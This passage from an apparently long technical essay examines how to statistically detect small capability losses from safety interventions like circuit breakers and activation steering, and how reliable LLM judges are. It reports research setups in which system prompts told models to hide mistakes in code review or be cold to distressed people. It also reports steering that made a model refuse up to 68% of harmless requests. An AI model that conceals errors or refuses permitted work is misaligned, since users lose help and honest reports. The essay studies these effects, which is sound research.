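| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

MT-Bench's 160 ratings count as 80 questions here because the two turns of a conversation are not independent. If a model misunderstands the first turn, it will probably do badly on the second as well.

With an SD of 1.5, the 95% interval around any MT-Bench difference is about ±0.33. Mistral scored 0.07 lower with circuit breakers, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.40 to a gain of 0.26. Detecting a true loss of 0.07 would take 3,600 questions. Zou and colleagues say that Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods, surpasses the original model's capabilities. Its MT-Bench score was 0.16 higher than the original's, which could easily be chance. Its average on the checkable tests was 3.1 points higher, which is better evidence for the claim.

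Zou and colleagues also ran an experiment without the examples of refusals that they normally used to preserve the model's existing behaviour. They concluded that this made the model more robust but less capable. Suppose the MT-Bench scores in a comparison like this were 7.5 and 7.1. The difference of 0.4 is significant (p ≈ 0.02), with an interval from 0.07 to 0.73, even though it is below the minimum detectable effect of 0.47. The minimum detectable effect is for planning a test, not for judging a measured loss. A true loss of 0.4 is below it because such a loss would produce a significant result only about 66% of the time.

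A significant result from a test this small is likely to exaggerate the loss, though. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) warns about this problem in language research generally. If the true loss is 0.1, a test with 80 questions gives a significant result about 9% of the time. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 0.33, more than three times the true loss, and about one in 17 significant results would show a gain instead of a loss. If developers report only significant losses, readers will overestimate how much safety interventions reduce capability.

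Win rates have a similar limit. Near a 50% win rate, a single win-or-loss result has a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 805 comparisons between the old and new versions, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.5/√805, or about 4.9 percentage points, which corresponds to a win rate of 45.1% for the new version. If half the comparisons were ties, each counted as half a win, the minimum would fall to 3.5 points.

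AlpacaEval normally compares each version with a third model, so the developer has to compare two win rates. The smallest detectable loss is then 7.0 points if the two versions' results are uncorrelated and 4.9 points if their correlation is 0.5. The judge's graded probabilities vary less than plain wins and losses, which lowers these figures somewhat. If the two versions are compared directly, one extra refusal per hundred requests lowers the win rate by half a point, and detecting that fall would take 78,400 win-or-loss judgments.

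### Where the variation comes from

There are two ways to reduce the number of questions: having each version answer a question several times, and having the judge rate each answer several times. Which works better depends on where the variation comes from. Miller's full formula separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question:

items needed = 2.8² × (item variance + old version's answer variance / K₁ + new version's answer variance / K₂) / loss²

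The item variance reflects how much the true change differs from question to question. K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers that the old and new versions write to each question. Miller counts all random variation in a score as answer variance, but for judge scores it is useful to separate out the judge's own inconsistency. If each version writes K answers per question and the judge rates each answer J times:

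variance = item part + 2 × (answer part + judge part / J) / K

Suppose the variance of 2.25 consists of 0.5 for the items, 0.5 for the answers of each model and 0.375 for the judging of each model. These are assumptions too. A loss of 0.1 then requires:

| Plan | Variance | Questions | Answers written | Judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, rated once | 2.25 | 1,764 | 3,528 | 3,528 |
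| One answer, rated four times | 1.69 | 1,323 | 2,646 | 10,584 |
| Four answers, each rated once | 0.94 | 735 | 5,880 | 5,880 |

Generating new answers to the same question works better than rating one answer repeatedly, because each new answer also gets a new rating, which averages out the variation in both answers and ratings. Using more questions is more efficient still. Repeated answers make sense when good questions are scarce, as they may be in a specialist field.

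Repeating the same questions doesn't reduce the error from variation between questions. With MT-Bench's 80 questions, the minimum detectable effect would still be 0.22 even if each version answered every question an unlimited number of times, so MT-Bench can't reliably detect a loss of 0.1 under these assumptions. A developer who cares only about those 80 questions can ignore this error, and would need about 17 answers per question from each version to detect a loss of 0.1. Caring only about a fixed set of questions might be reasonable if they are a company's 80 most common customer requests.

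The judge's part of 0.375 is close to the variance in Yagubyan's study, where repeated scores of the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, a variance of 0.36. The other parts depend heavily on the questions and the intervention, so it's best to measure them in a pilot. In the pilot, both versions answer perhaps 100 questions several times, and the judge rates some of the answers twice. The variation between ratings of the same answer gives the judge's part, the additional variation between answers to the same question gives the answer part, and the rest is the item part.

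A pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many items are needed. With 100 questions and roughly normal differences, the estimated variance has a margin of error of about 28%, so if the estimate is 1,764 items, the number needed could be from about 1,270 to 2,260. The uncertainty is larger if the intervention turns a few answers into refusals, because a pilot may include several of these or none.

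Miller warns against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers more consistent. Suppose the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, the same as the total variance before, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances are instead spread evenly from one third to 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75%. The developer would then be measuring a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

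On multiple-choice tests that need no written reasoning, the developer can do better by using the probability that the model gives to the correct option as the score. In the true-or-false example, this removes two thirds of the variance.

Human ratings also vary because some raters are stricter than others, and raters may respond differently to each model. Card and colleagues estimated this variation from several large datasets and simulated typical studies. With 100 items and three raters per item, most such studies could reliably detect only a difference of 0.2 or more on a scale of 0 to 1, equivalent to 1.8 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05, or 0.45 points, took at least ten ratings per item. So when the loss is 0.1 points, a small human study that finds no difference can't show whether a judge's result is correct.

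### Questions that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Many tests contain several questions about one passage, or many prompts written from one template. If the new version does worse on one of them, it will probably do worse on the others, so ten related questions contain less information than ten unrelated ones. The number of items has to be multiplied by:

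design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

If the 1,764 prompts came in groups of ten, and the changes in score on prompts from the same group had a correlation of 0.1, the developer would need about 3,350 prompts.

The effect can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that ignores the grouping. The required number of questions grows with the square of this ratio, so about nine times as many are needed. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correct standard error was only 10% larger.

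Kotawala examined ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect such a gap. But much of the gap came from particular subjects. Allowing for this raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the test contains.

This correction matters if the developer wants to conclude that the model would also do worse on subjects outside the test. A model that gets worse only at chemistry has still got worse on a test that includes chemistry, and the developer can say so without the correction. Safety interventions may well have uneven effects like this, since many of them target particular knowledge.

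Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. *When LLMs get significantly worse* points out that if a developer counts ten reruns of each question as ten questions, even a meaningless difference can become highly statistically significant. The developer has to average the scores for each question before running the test.

### Tests with right-or-wrong answers

On a checkable test, only the answers that flip between right and wrong show whether accuracy changed. If the intervention had no effect on accuracy, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the p-value in the exact one-sided McNemar test from *When LLMs get significantly worse* is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses.

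The same reasoning shows how little some tests can detect. In Huang and colleagues' study, s1.1-32B solved three fewer of AIME24's 30 problems after training on SafeChain. Even if only three results changed, chance alone would make all three losses 12.5% of the time, the same as getting three heads in three coin tosses. If other results changed too, the evidence of a loss is weaker still.

For larger tests, the variance of the differences is almost equal to the share of answers that flip, so:

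items needed ≈ 2.8² × share that flip / loss²

If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, detecting a loss of one percentage point at the two-sided 5% level takes about 7,840 items. About 430 answers would go from right to wrong and 350 from wrong to right. With the same share of flips, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points on GPQA's 198 questions and 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro.

The 10% is an assumption, but *When LLMs get significantly worse* measured flips for several kinds of compression on six benchmarks with up to 25,282 items. The last column applies the formula to those measurements.

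| Change to the model | Results that flipped | Items needed for a one-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, same command run again | 1.3% | about 1,000 |
| 8-bit compression | 3.2–9.0% | about 2,500–7,100 |
| 4-bit compression | 10.6–12.6% | about 8,300–9,900 |
| Removing half the weights, then retraining | 21.0% | about 16,500 |

The table leaves out one 4-bit model whose results collapsed, apparently because of a software bug. A safety intervention could fall anywhere in this range, and a developer can find out where by running both versions on a few hundred items. Some flips are unrelated to the intervention. Rerunning the same model changed 1.3% of the results even at temperature 0, and using different software or hardware changed up to 2.8%, because rounding errors add up differently. Both versions should therefore run on the same system.

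The test uses only the flips, but for a fixed loss, more flips make the loss harder to detect. The extra flips must be nearly balanced between the two directions, so they add noise without adding any loss.

If both versions get about half the questions right and 10% of results flip between them, a paired test needs a fifth as many items as an unpaired one. This fivefold gain is larger than the 2.15-fold median in Kotawala's comparisons, most of which were between models from different developers.

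#### A drop of 0.3 points

*When LLMs get significantly worse* tested Llama-3.3 70B with part of its working memory, the key-value cache, stored in 8 bits instead of 16. Of 20,282 results, 453 went from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, a net drop of 0.29 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

Such a test does not reliably detect a loss of 0.3 points. If the true loss were 0.29, the test would detect it only about 64% of the time. For 80% power, the true loss would have to be about 0.36 points, or 0.40 with a two-sided test. The observed drop would also have just missed significance in a two-sided test, which doubles the p-value to 0.05.

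A one-sided test is sensible if the only question is whether capability fell. It replaces 2.8 in the formula with about 2.49, which reduces the number of items needed by about a fifth. The developer has to choose it before seeing the results, because choosing the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false positives.

A developer with several benchmarks also has to decide how to combine them. *When LLMs get significantly worse* compares three methods. Pooling all the items works best when the loss is spread across the benchmarks. Testing the largest standardized drop works best when only one benchmark is affected, as might happen if unlearning damaged a model's knowledge of chemistry. Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks and does reasonably well in both cases. The study flagged a model if any of the three methods gave a p-value below 0.05, which raises the false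 positive rate somewhat above 5%.

Testing many abilities separately requires more items. A developer who checks ten abilities and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can test each at the 0.5% level, which takes about 1.7 times as many items per ability. Adding items until the result becomes significant also produces false alarms. Kotawala found that a test that accounts for checking the results at any time needed about twice as many items on MMLU-Pro.

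### Removing items that rarely change

Items that never flip cost money to run but don't affect McNemar's test, so in theory a developer could remove all of them without losing power. The loss would be a larger share of a smaller set of items, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

It is hard to know in advance which items will flip. *When LLMs get significantly worse* proposes running the original model several times with some randomness and removing questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong. The researchers ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.3 and found 5,604 such questions. They removed nearly half of the test on this basis, though the counts they report don't quite add up. The smaller test kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. If the lost flips were typical, the removal reduced power only as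 much as removing 11–14% of the items at random would have.

Removing the items a model answers consistently is riskier when testing a safety intervention than when testing compression. Compression disturbs a model slightly everywhere, so the answers most likely to change are the ones it was already unsure of. Safety training can make a model refuse a chemistry question that it previously answered correctly every time, and the procedure would have removed that question. A developer who wants to use a smaller test should keep a random sample of the stable items and give their results extra weight to make up for the ones removed.

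Selecting items also changes the size of the measured loss. If all the flips are in half of the test, a one-point loss on the full test is a two-point loss on that half. The selection must not favor the old version. If a developer keeps only questions that the old version got right in one run, some of those answers were lucky, and even the old version would score lower on a second run.

Evaluators could apply the same idea to judge scores by choosing prompts on which the old version's scores vary from run to run. That would exclude many prompts whose answers always get a 10, where a small loss often doesn't show.

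### Turning scores into passes and failures

Some developers turn a judge's rating into a pass or a failure, for example by counting every score of 7 or more as a pass. This makes the results easier to explain but usually discards information. With that cutoff, a fall from 10 to 7 has no effect on the result, while a fall from 7 to 6 changes a pass to a failure.

Suppose the scores are roughly normal, with the standard deviation of 2 and correlation of 0.72 from the first example, and the pass mark is at the mean. A loss of 0.1 points then lowers the pass rate by about 2 percentage points, and about 24% of items change between pass and fail. Detecting the loss from pass/fail results would take about 4,800 items, compared with 1,764 using the scores themselves. A pass mark further from the mean would require more items.

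*When LLMs get significantly worse* found the same problem in real data. The researchers scored answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by how closely the wording matched a correct answer. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B scored 1.0 points lower than the original on a 100-point scale. The p-value for this drop was 0.0014 with the full scores and 0.047 with each score reduced to pass or fail. Counting only which version scored higher on each question gave 0.0018. On the 4-bit version, that method was much less sensitive than the full scores, with a p-value of 0.023 instead of 0.00001, probably because it ignores how large each drop is.

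For graded scores, the researchers recommend a permutation test. If the two versions are equally good, it shouldn't matter which score came from which version. A program therefore swaps the two scores on a random half of the items, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled results with a loss at least as large as the observed one. The scores don't need to be normally distributed, which is useful when most answers get a 9 or a 10.

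Counting passes and failures works well when the loss is itself all or nothing, as with refusals.

### Why the two kinds of test are hard to compare

In the example, detecting a loss of 0.1 points on the judge's rating scale took 1,764 items, while detecting a net loss of one correct answer in a hundred on a checkable test took 7,840. These losses are not the same size, so we can't conclude from the item counts that the judge is over four times as efficient.

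To compare them, a developer has to know how much the judge lowers its rating when a correct answer becomes wrong. Suppose one correct answer in 40 becomes wrong, a loss of 2.5 percentage points. With 10% of results flipping, a checkable test needs about 1,250 items to detect it. The number of items that the judge needs depends on the penalty:

| Average penalty for a wrong answer | Fall in mean rating | Items needed with a judge |
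|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.10 | 1,764 |
| 2 points | 0.05 | about 7,060 |
| 1 point | 0.025 | about 28,200 |
| None | 0 | no number is enough |

The checkable test needs fewer items in every row, but that depends on the assumed variances. If the differences in ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 and the penalty were 4 points, the judge would need only 784 items. If the intervention harmed tone or completeness, the comparison would reverse, because a checkable test might not detect the loss.

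A developer can estimate the penalty by having the judge rate correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. The estimate is valid only for similar questions and errors.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

With 80 questions and the assumptions above, a test would miss a true loss of 0.1 points about nine times out of ten. Finding no significant loss is therefore not enough to conclude that an intervention caused no loss, though developers often draw that conclusion.

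Nearly equal losses can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Llama-3.3 70B lost 0.29 points with the 8-bit cache, which was significant, and 0.20 points with a different kind of 8-bit compression, which was not (p = 0.06). It would be a mistake to conclude that only the first method damaged the model.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much more often 25 judges changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded than when they were repeated unchanged. For each judge and task, they also calculated the smallest effect they could have detected with 80% power. In 36 of the 87 results they considered usable, the measured effect was smaller than that, and they call these results "uninformative rather than null".

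That warning is useful but too strong for some of the results. After correction for multiple comparisons, 68 of the 87 effects were significant, so at least 17 of the 36 must have been significant. An effect can be smaller than the minimum detectable effect and still be distinguishable from zero, as in the MT-Bench example with scores of 7.5 and 7.1. The confidence interval is a better guide to the result of a finished test.

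#### Testing against a margin

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the intervention causes an unacceptable loss. The developer first sets a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and the test checks whether the data rule out a loss at least that large. If the evaluation is small or noisy, an equivalence test fails to show that the intervention is harmless, whereas an ordinary test becomes more likely to give a reassuring result.

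Strictly, an equivalence test also has to rule out a gain larger than the margin. To show only that the loss is acceptable, a one-sided version is enough, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. With a 5% error rate, the calculation is:

largest plausible loss = measured loss + 1.645 × standard error

If the upper confidence limit on the loss is below the margin, the developer can conclude that the loss is acceptable. For Mistral with circuit breakers, the limit is 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.168, or about 0.35 points, so the test supports a claim that the loss is smaller than that. Zou and colleagues describe the fall in performance as less than 1%, or 0.076 points. They would have needed about 2,400 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the true loss was below that margin, even if the circuit breakers did no harm.

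The number of items depends on both the margin and the true loss. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the requirements for 80% power are:

| Aim | True loss | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a loss (two-sided test) | 0.1 | 1,764 |
| Show that the loss is below 0.2 | 0 | about 350 |
| Show that the loss is below 0.1 | 0 | about 1,390 |
| Show that the loss is below 0.1 | 0.05 | about 5,560 |

A full equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 would need about 1,930 items if the true difference were zero. The last row of the table needs the most items because the true loss is close to the margin. An intervention that causes a small but acceptable loss therefore needs a larger test than one that causes no loss.

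The calculation also works for checkable tests. The second kind of compression lowered the 70B model's measured score by 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.13, so losses above about 0.41 points are implausible. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.04 points higher than the original, with a standard error of 0.19, so losses above 0.27 points are implausible. Neither result was significant, but the 8B result is better evidence that compression was harmless, despite its larger standard error.

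The developer should base the margin on what users can tolerate, and has to set it before seeing the scores. If the judge takes off four points for each wrong answer, even a margin of 0.1 allows one correct answer in 40 to become wrong. A company that uses the model for medical advice would probably want a much smaller margin on factual questions and could accept a larger one on style, so it would need a separate test for each.

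Bellibatlu and colleagues used a margin for a related purpose. They treated 2 percentage points as the smallest change in a judge's agreement that would matter in practice, and tested whether the average effect of rewording exceeded it. The effect clearly did for ratings of coherence (18.1 points) and factuality (5.7 points). The effects for preference and relevance were 4.5 and 3.4 points, but these estimates were too uncertain to show that the effects exceeded the margin. An equivalence test would be needed to show that they were below it.

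An equivalence test can also give false reassurance if the judge is biased towards the new version, and adding items would only make the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

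## Trials that measured the loss in more than one way

More items and better statistics can't help if the judge's scores don't reflect the damage. The most direct way to check whether they do is to measure one intervention with both a judge and checkable tests, or to damage answers by a known amount and see whether their ratings fall. Researchers have come closest to this with activation steering, because they can adjust its strength without retraining the model.

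### Three ways of steering two models

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering as a defence against malicious instructions. Their system prompts told Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to hide a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to be cold towards people in distress. The steering was meant to make the models honest or compassionate again.

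To find a direction for honesty, they had the model respond to 50 scenarios under an honest prompt and a dishonest one. They averaged the activations at one layer over each answer and fitted a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier provides a direction and a threshold, m. Each token has a position p along that direction, and a position below m counts as dishonest. The three methods change the position in different ways:

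SwFC: new p = p + α × (average honest position − average dishonest position)

StTP: new p = average honest position + α × (standard deviation of honest positions), if p < m

StMP: new p = p + 2α(m − p), if p < m

Values of the strength, α, aren't comparable between methods. SwFC pushes every token by the same amount. StTP and StMP change only tokens below the threshold. StTP moves them all to the same target, while StMP moves each one in proportion to its distance below the threshold.

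Herbster and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. For AlpacaEval, the judge compared the steered model with the same model unsteered. On the honesty and compassion prompts, another judge rated coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows the strength they chose for each method. Without steering or malicious instructions, coherence was 94 or 95.

| Model and trait | Method (strength) | Coherence | Capability tests |
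|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | SwFC (4) | 89 | all three fell |
| Llama, honesty | StTP (36) | 87 | large loss |
| Llama, honesty | StMP (4) | 89 | best preserved |
| Llama, compassion | SwFC (2) | 87 | all three fell |
| Llama, compassion | StTP (24) | 91 | preserved |
| Llama, compassion | StMP (3) | 95 | best preserved |
| Qwen, honesty | SwFC (5) | 93 | collapsed at higher strengths |
| Qwen, honesty | StTP (36) | 92 | MMLU within about 0.6 points |
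| Qwen, honesty | StMP (4) | 93 | MMLU within about 2.5 points |
| Qwen, compassion | SwFC (3) | 95 | MMLU fell |
| Qwen, compassion | StTP (24) | 95 | MMLU within about 2.5 points |
| Qwen, compassion | StMP (4) | 95 | MMLU within about 2.5 points |

On Llama, SwFC lowered MMLU and both judge-based scores at the chosen strengths, and performance collapsed at higher strengths. This is good evidence that judge scores fall when the capability loss is large. It doesn't show that the same errors lowered all three scores, because the three benchmarks have different questions. The judge scores may have fallen because answers were rambling or irrelevant, and the MMLU score because the model lost knowledge.

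StTP's large loss on Llama plausibly came from changing tokens that had nothing to do with lying. Herbster and colleagues found that ordinary text, such as MMLU questions, lay near or below the honesty threshold in that model, so the method altered it too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0 and honest positions average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. StTP at a strength of 36 moves a token from −0.05 to 4.6, while StMP at a strength of 4 moves it only to 0.35. StTP can therefore do far more harm than StMP to text close to the threshold.

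The results on Qwen are closer to the small losses that developers worry about. Herbster and colleagues say that StTP and StMP kept all three benchmark scores close to the originals, with MMLU within about 2.5 points. If they used all 14,042 MMLU questions and a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong, a loss of 2.5 points would be about nine standard errors, so it would almost certainly be real. MT-Bench has only 80 questions and can easily miss a loss that would matter to users. An MT-Bench score close to the original could therefore mean either that the judge overlooked a decline or that the open-ended answers were as good as before.

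#### Whether coherence gave a warning

The coherence ratings were a poor guide to capability. Qwen's coherence stayed at 95 under compassion steering with SwFC, but its MMLU score fell. Under honesty steering, Llama's coherence was 89 with both SwFC and StMP, though SwFC lowered all three capability scores and StMP preserved them best.

There are two good reasons not to attribute this to a flaw in the judge. First, the coherence ratings came from answers about concealed mistakes and emotional distress, written under a malicious prompt, while the capability scores came from other questions. Second, the judge's instructions were to rate only the quality of the language, such as fluency, structure and grammar, so a fluent wrong answer should have received a high rating.

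The choice of strengths matters even more. Herbster and colleagues looked for the strength that best restored honesty or compassion while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. This ruled out strengths at which coherence fell sharply, but capability still fell at some of the strengths that passed. A developer who tunes an intervention with a coherence check could also choose a strength that reduces capability.

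One comparison used the same 20 five-turn conversations for both measures. In them, Llama answered questions about a failure it was trying to hide. Coherence scores stayed close to normal with all three steering methods, but a program that counted repeated sentences and four-word phrases found the most repetition with SwFC and the least with StMP. If the judge rated each reply on its own, it couldn't have detected repetition across replies, which people would probably notice in a long conversation.

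Fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers to safety prompts, and automated safety judgments of those answers are unreliable. The choice of safety benchmark or evaluator can change the conclusion about what fine-tuning did. If a judge rates gibberish as safe because it contains no usable instructions, damaging the model will appear to make it safer. Developers therefore need to check coherence on safety prompts as well as on ordinary requests.

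#### Milder strengths

Herbster and colleagues also steered Llama away from toxic language, and for this they report AlpacaEval win rates at several strengths:

| Method | Strength | Win rate against the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| SwFC | 1 | 37% |
| SwFC | 3 | 6% |
| SwFC | 4 | 1% |
| StTP | all strengths tested | 44–51% |
| StMP | all strengths tested | 49–53% |

The judge's scores fell clearly even at SwFC's lowest strength, but that strength of 1 is already strong, because it moves every token by the full distance between the average toxic and non-toxic positions. Herbster and colleagues don't report MMLU scores for toxicity steering, so we don't know whether a test with checkable answers would have shown the decline at a lower or higher strength.

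They describe StTP and StMP as restoring polite answers "at no measurable cost", which may be too generous to StTP. If they used the standard AlpacaEval set of 805 prompts, chance would usually move a win rate by no more than about 3.5 points. A win rate of 44% would probably be a real loss, even allowing for its being the lowest of several results.

Coherence ratings again showed little of the loss. At a strength of 3, SwFC had a coherence rating of 90.5, compared with 93.5 for the unsteered model with a normal prompt, but its win rate was 6%. The two results came from different prompts and from steering at different layers (26 and 29), so they don't describe exactly the same intervention. Still, an intervention can evidently leave the prose readable while making the answers much worse than the originals.

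### Refusal steering in 2024

An earlier experiment shows how much capability a model can lose while still writing fluently. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that were active when Phi-3 refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, picked one that reliably increased refusals, and fixed it at a high value while the model wrote.

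| Measure | No steering | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made Phi-3 refuse far more harmless requests, but its benchmark scores fell because it chose wrong answers more often. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the benchmark questions. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C much more than any other.

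The researchers say that the model remained coherent overall, but they measured its general performance with checkable tests, so it is unknown whether an LLM judge would have noticed the damage. In a second experiment, increasing a feature related to philosophy also lowered the test scores, and in one answer the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A judge that can identify Turing would catch this error, but it might miss one about a less famous subject in an equally fluent sentence.

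The philosophy result also shows that the losses weren't specific to safety. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a general limitation of steering with such features. Later methods may do less damage, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current practice.

The table also gives developers a reason to test mild interventions directly rather than extrapolate from strong ones. Raising the feature from 10 to 12 increased the loss on MMLU from 10 points to 33. A straight line through those two results would predict a gain of about 100 points at a setting of zero, which is absurd.

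### Fifteen measures of steering

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built SteerScope, an evaluation suite that comes closer to the comparison we need. Its 15 measures include judge ratings and four checkable tests of capability: MMLU, MATH, the language test SuperGLUE, and IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer follows instructions. They applied the suite to 23 methods on two small Gemma models and varied the strength of most of them.

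The methods had to make a model bring up a particular concept in its answers, whatever the question. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The table shows the average drops in relevance and fluency for five of the methods on English prompts, using the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Drop in relevance | Drop in fluency |
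|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR (steering at all layers) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

The fixed prompt made answers slightly more fluent but much less relevant. Someone who checked only fluency would have missed this loss. Part of it was intentional, though, because the prompt told the model to mention the concept even if it had nothing to do with the question, which safety interventions don't usually do.

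The checkable tests didn't agree perfectly with the judge or with one another. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods by how much they worsened each measure, the rankings varied a good deal on the 2-billion-parameter model and less on the larger one. The main exception was the ranking for needless refusals, which correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. This is further evidence that developers should count refusals separately.

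Some weak interventions improved the smaller model's MMLU score. These gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of steering, so the concept itself seems to have mattered. A weak intervention can therefore raise the score on one test for an incidental reason, and a small gain on MMLU doesn't rule out a loss elsewhere.

SteerScope also includes a control that would be useful in trials of safety interventions. Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training examples before calculating a steering direction, so the resulting direction had no particular meaning. Steering the larger model in that direction lowered relevance by 0.016 and fluency by 0.026. If steering towards refusal caused no more damage than steering by the same amount in a random direction, there would be no reason to attribute the damage to refusal.

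The judge's three-level scale detects small losses poorly. An answer gets the top mark for fluency if it is "almost perfect" and for relevance if it is clearly related to the request, so an answer can get much less useful without losing a point. The evidence that the judge agrees with people is also limited. It comes from an earlier benchmark with the same instructions, in which five people each rated 30 answers. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between people.

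### Dose-response tests

In medicine, a dose-response test checks whether a larger dose has a larger effect. To test a judge the same way, one adds increasing amounts of damage and checks whether its ratings fall steadily. A judge whose ratings don't respond to serious damage can't detect that kind of capability loss.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They gave GPT-5 mini a classification task, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and added more and more noise to the input. For text, they dropped words, swapped letters and made typing errors. They ran each noise level five times and fitted a straight line:

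accuracy = intercept + slope × noise level + error

The judge passes if the slope is significantly below zero. It passed on all four text datasets, with slopes from −0.21 to −0.42. It did much worse on tables of numbers, where accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification datasets and 5 of 21 datasets that required predicting a number.

When noise makes no difference to a judge's performance, the judge may be relying on something other than the data, such as answers memorised from training. Khomiakov and Frellsen favour this explanation but can't confirm it. Another possibility is a floor effect, because accuracy that is already close to guessing can't fall much further. They found lower median accuracy on the datasets where noise made no difference (61.8%, compared with 69.1% on the others), but the 95% interval for this gap ran from −3.6 to 18.6 points, so it could be due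 to chance.

This protocol tests a different response from the one that matters for capability cost. Khomiakov and Frellsen damaged the judge's own input and expected its accuracy to fall. To test a helpfulness judge, a developer would damage the answers it rates and expect lower scores. A judge could pass the first test and fail the second if it processes text accurately but lacks the knowledge needed to recognize a factual error.

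Suppose a developer takes several hundred correct answers and makes copies with one, two, three and four errors in each. The average scores might be:

| Errors per answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 |

The judge deducted nothing for the first two errors in these answers, so it would miss a safety intervention that put one mistake in an otherwise good answer. A straight line fitted to the scores hides this, because it falls by 0.34 points per error and, with enough answers, that slope would be highly significant. Khomiakov and Frellsen acknowledge that a straight line can miss such patterns. To test whether the judge detects small losses, the developer should compare the answers given the lightest dose of errors directly with the undamaged ones.

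The test has to vary how serious the damage is within each answer. Increasing the number of damaged answers is less informative, because if the judge rates each answer separately, damaging twice as many doubles the expected fall in the mean score.

### Null tests

A null test gives the judge outputs of equal quality and counts how often it reports a difference. For example, a judge may prefer one of two identical answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls these false alarms "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces even in complete darkness.

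In their main experiment, Usami and colleagues tested two Qwen models as judges, with neutral and strict instructions, on 102 items from RewardBench 2, a set of requests with better and worse answers. On each item, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy, and then with a worse answer of similar length. A tie between a better and a worse answer counted as a miss.

| Judge and instructions | Preferences between identical answers | Better answer chosen |
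|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% |

All four combinations passed the null test, with a 95% upper limit of 2.9% on the rate of false alarms. But Qwen2.5-32B with strict instructions chose the better answer in just over half of the pairs. A judge that always declares a tie would pass a null test perfectly but never detect a loss, so the developer also has to test a judge on pairs with a real difference.

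An average can also hide a weakness here. In a larger, 485-item test, another Qwen model met the researchers' standards for both false alarms and correct choices. But under strict instructions, it chose the better answer on only 58 of the 154 items about following instructions precisely. This judge would therefore be a poor choice for measuring whether a safety intervention harmed that ability.

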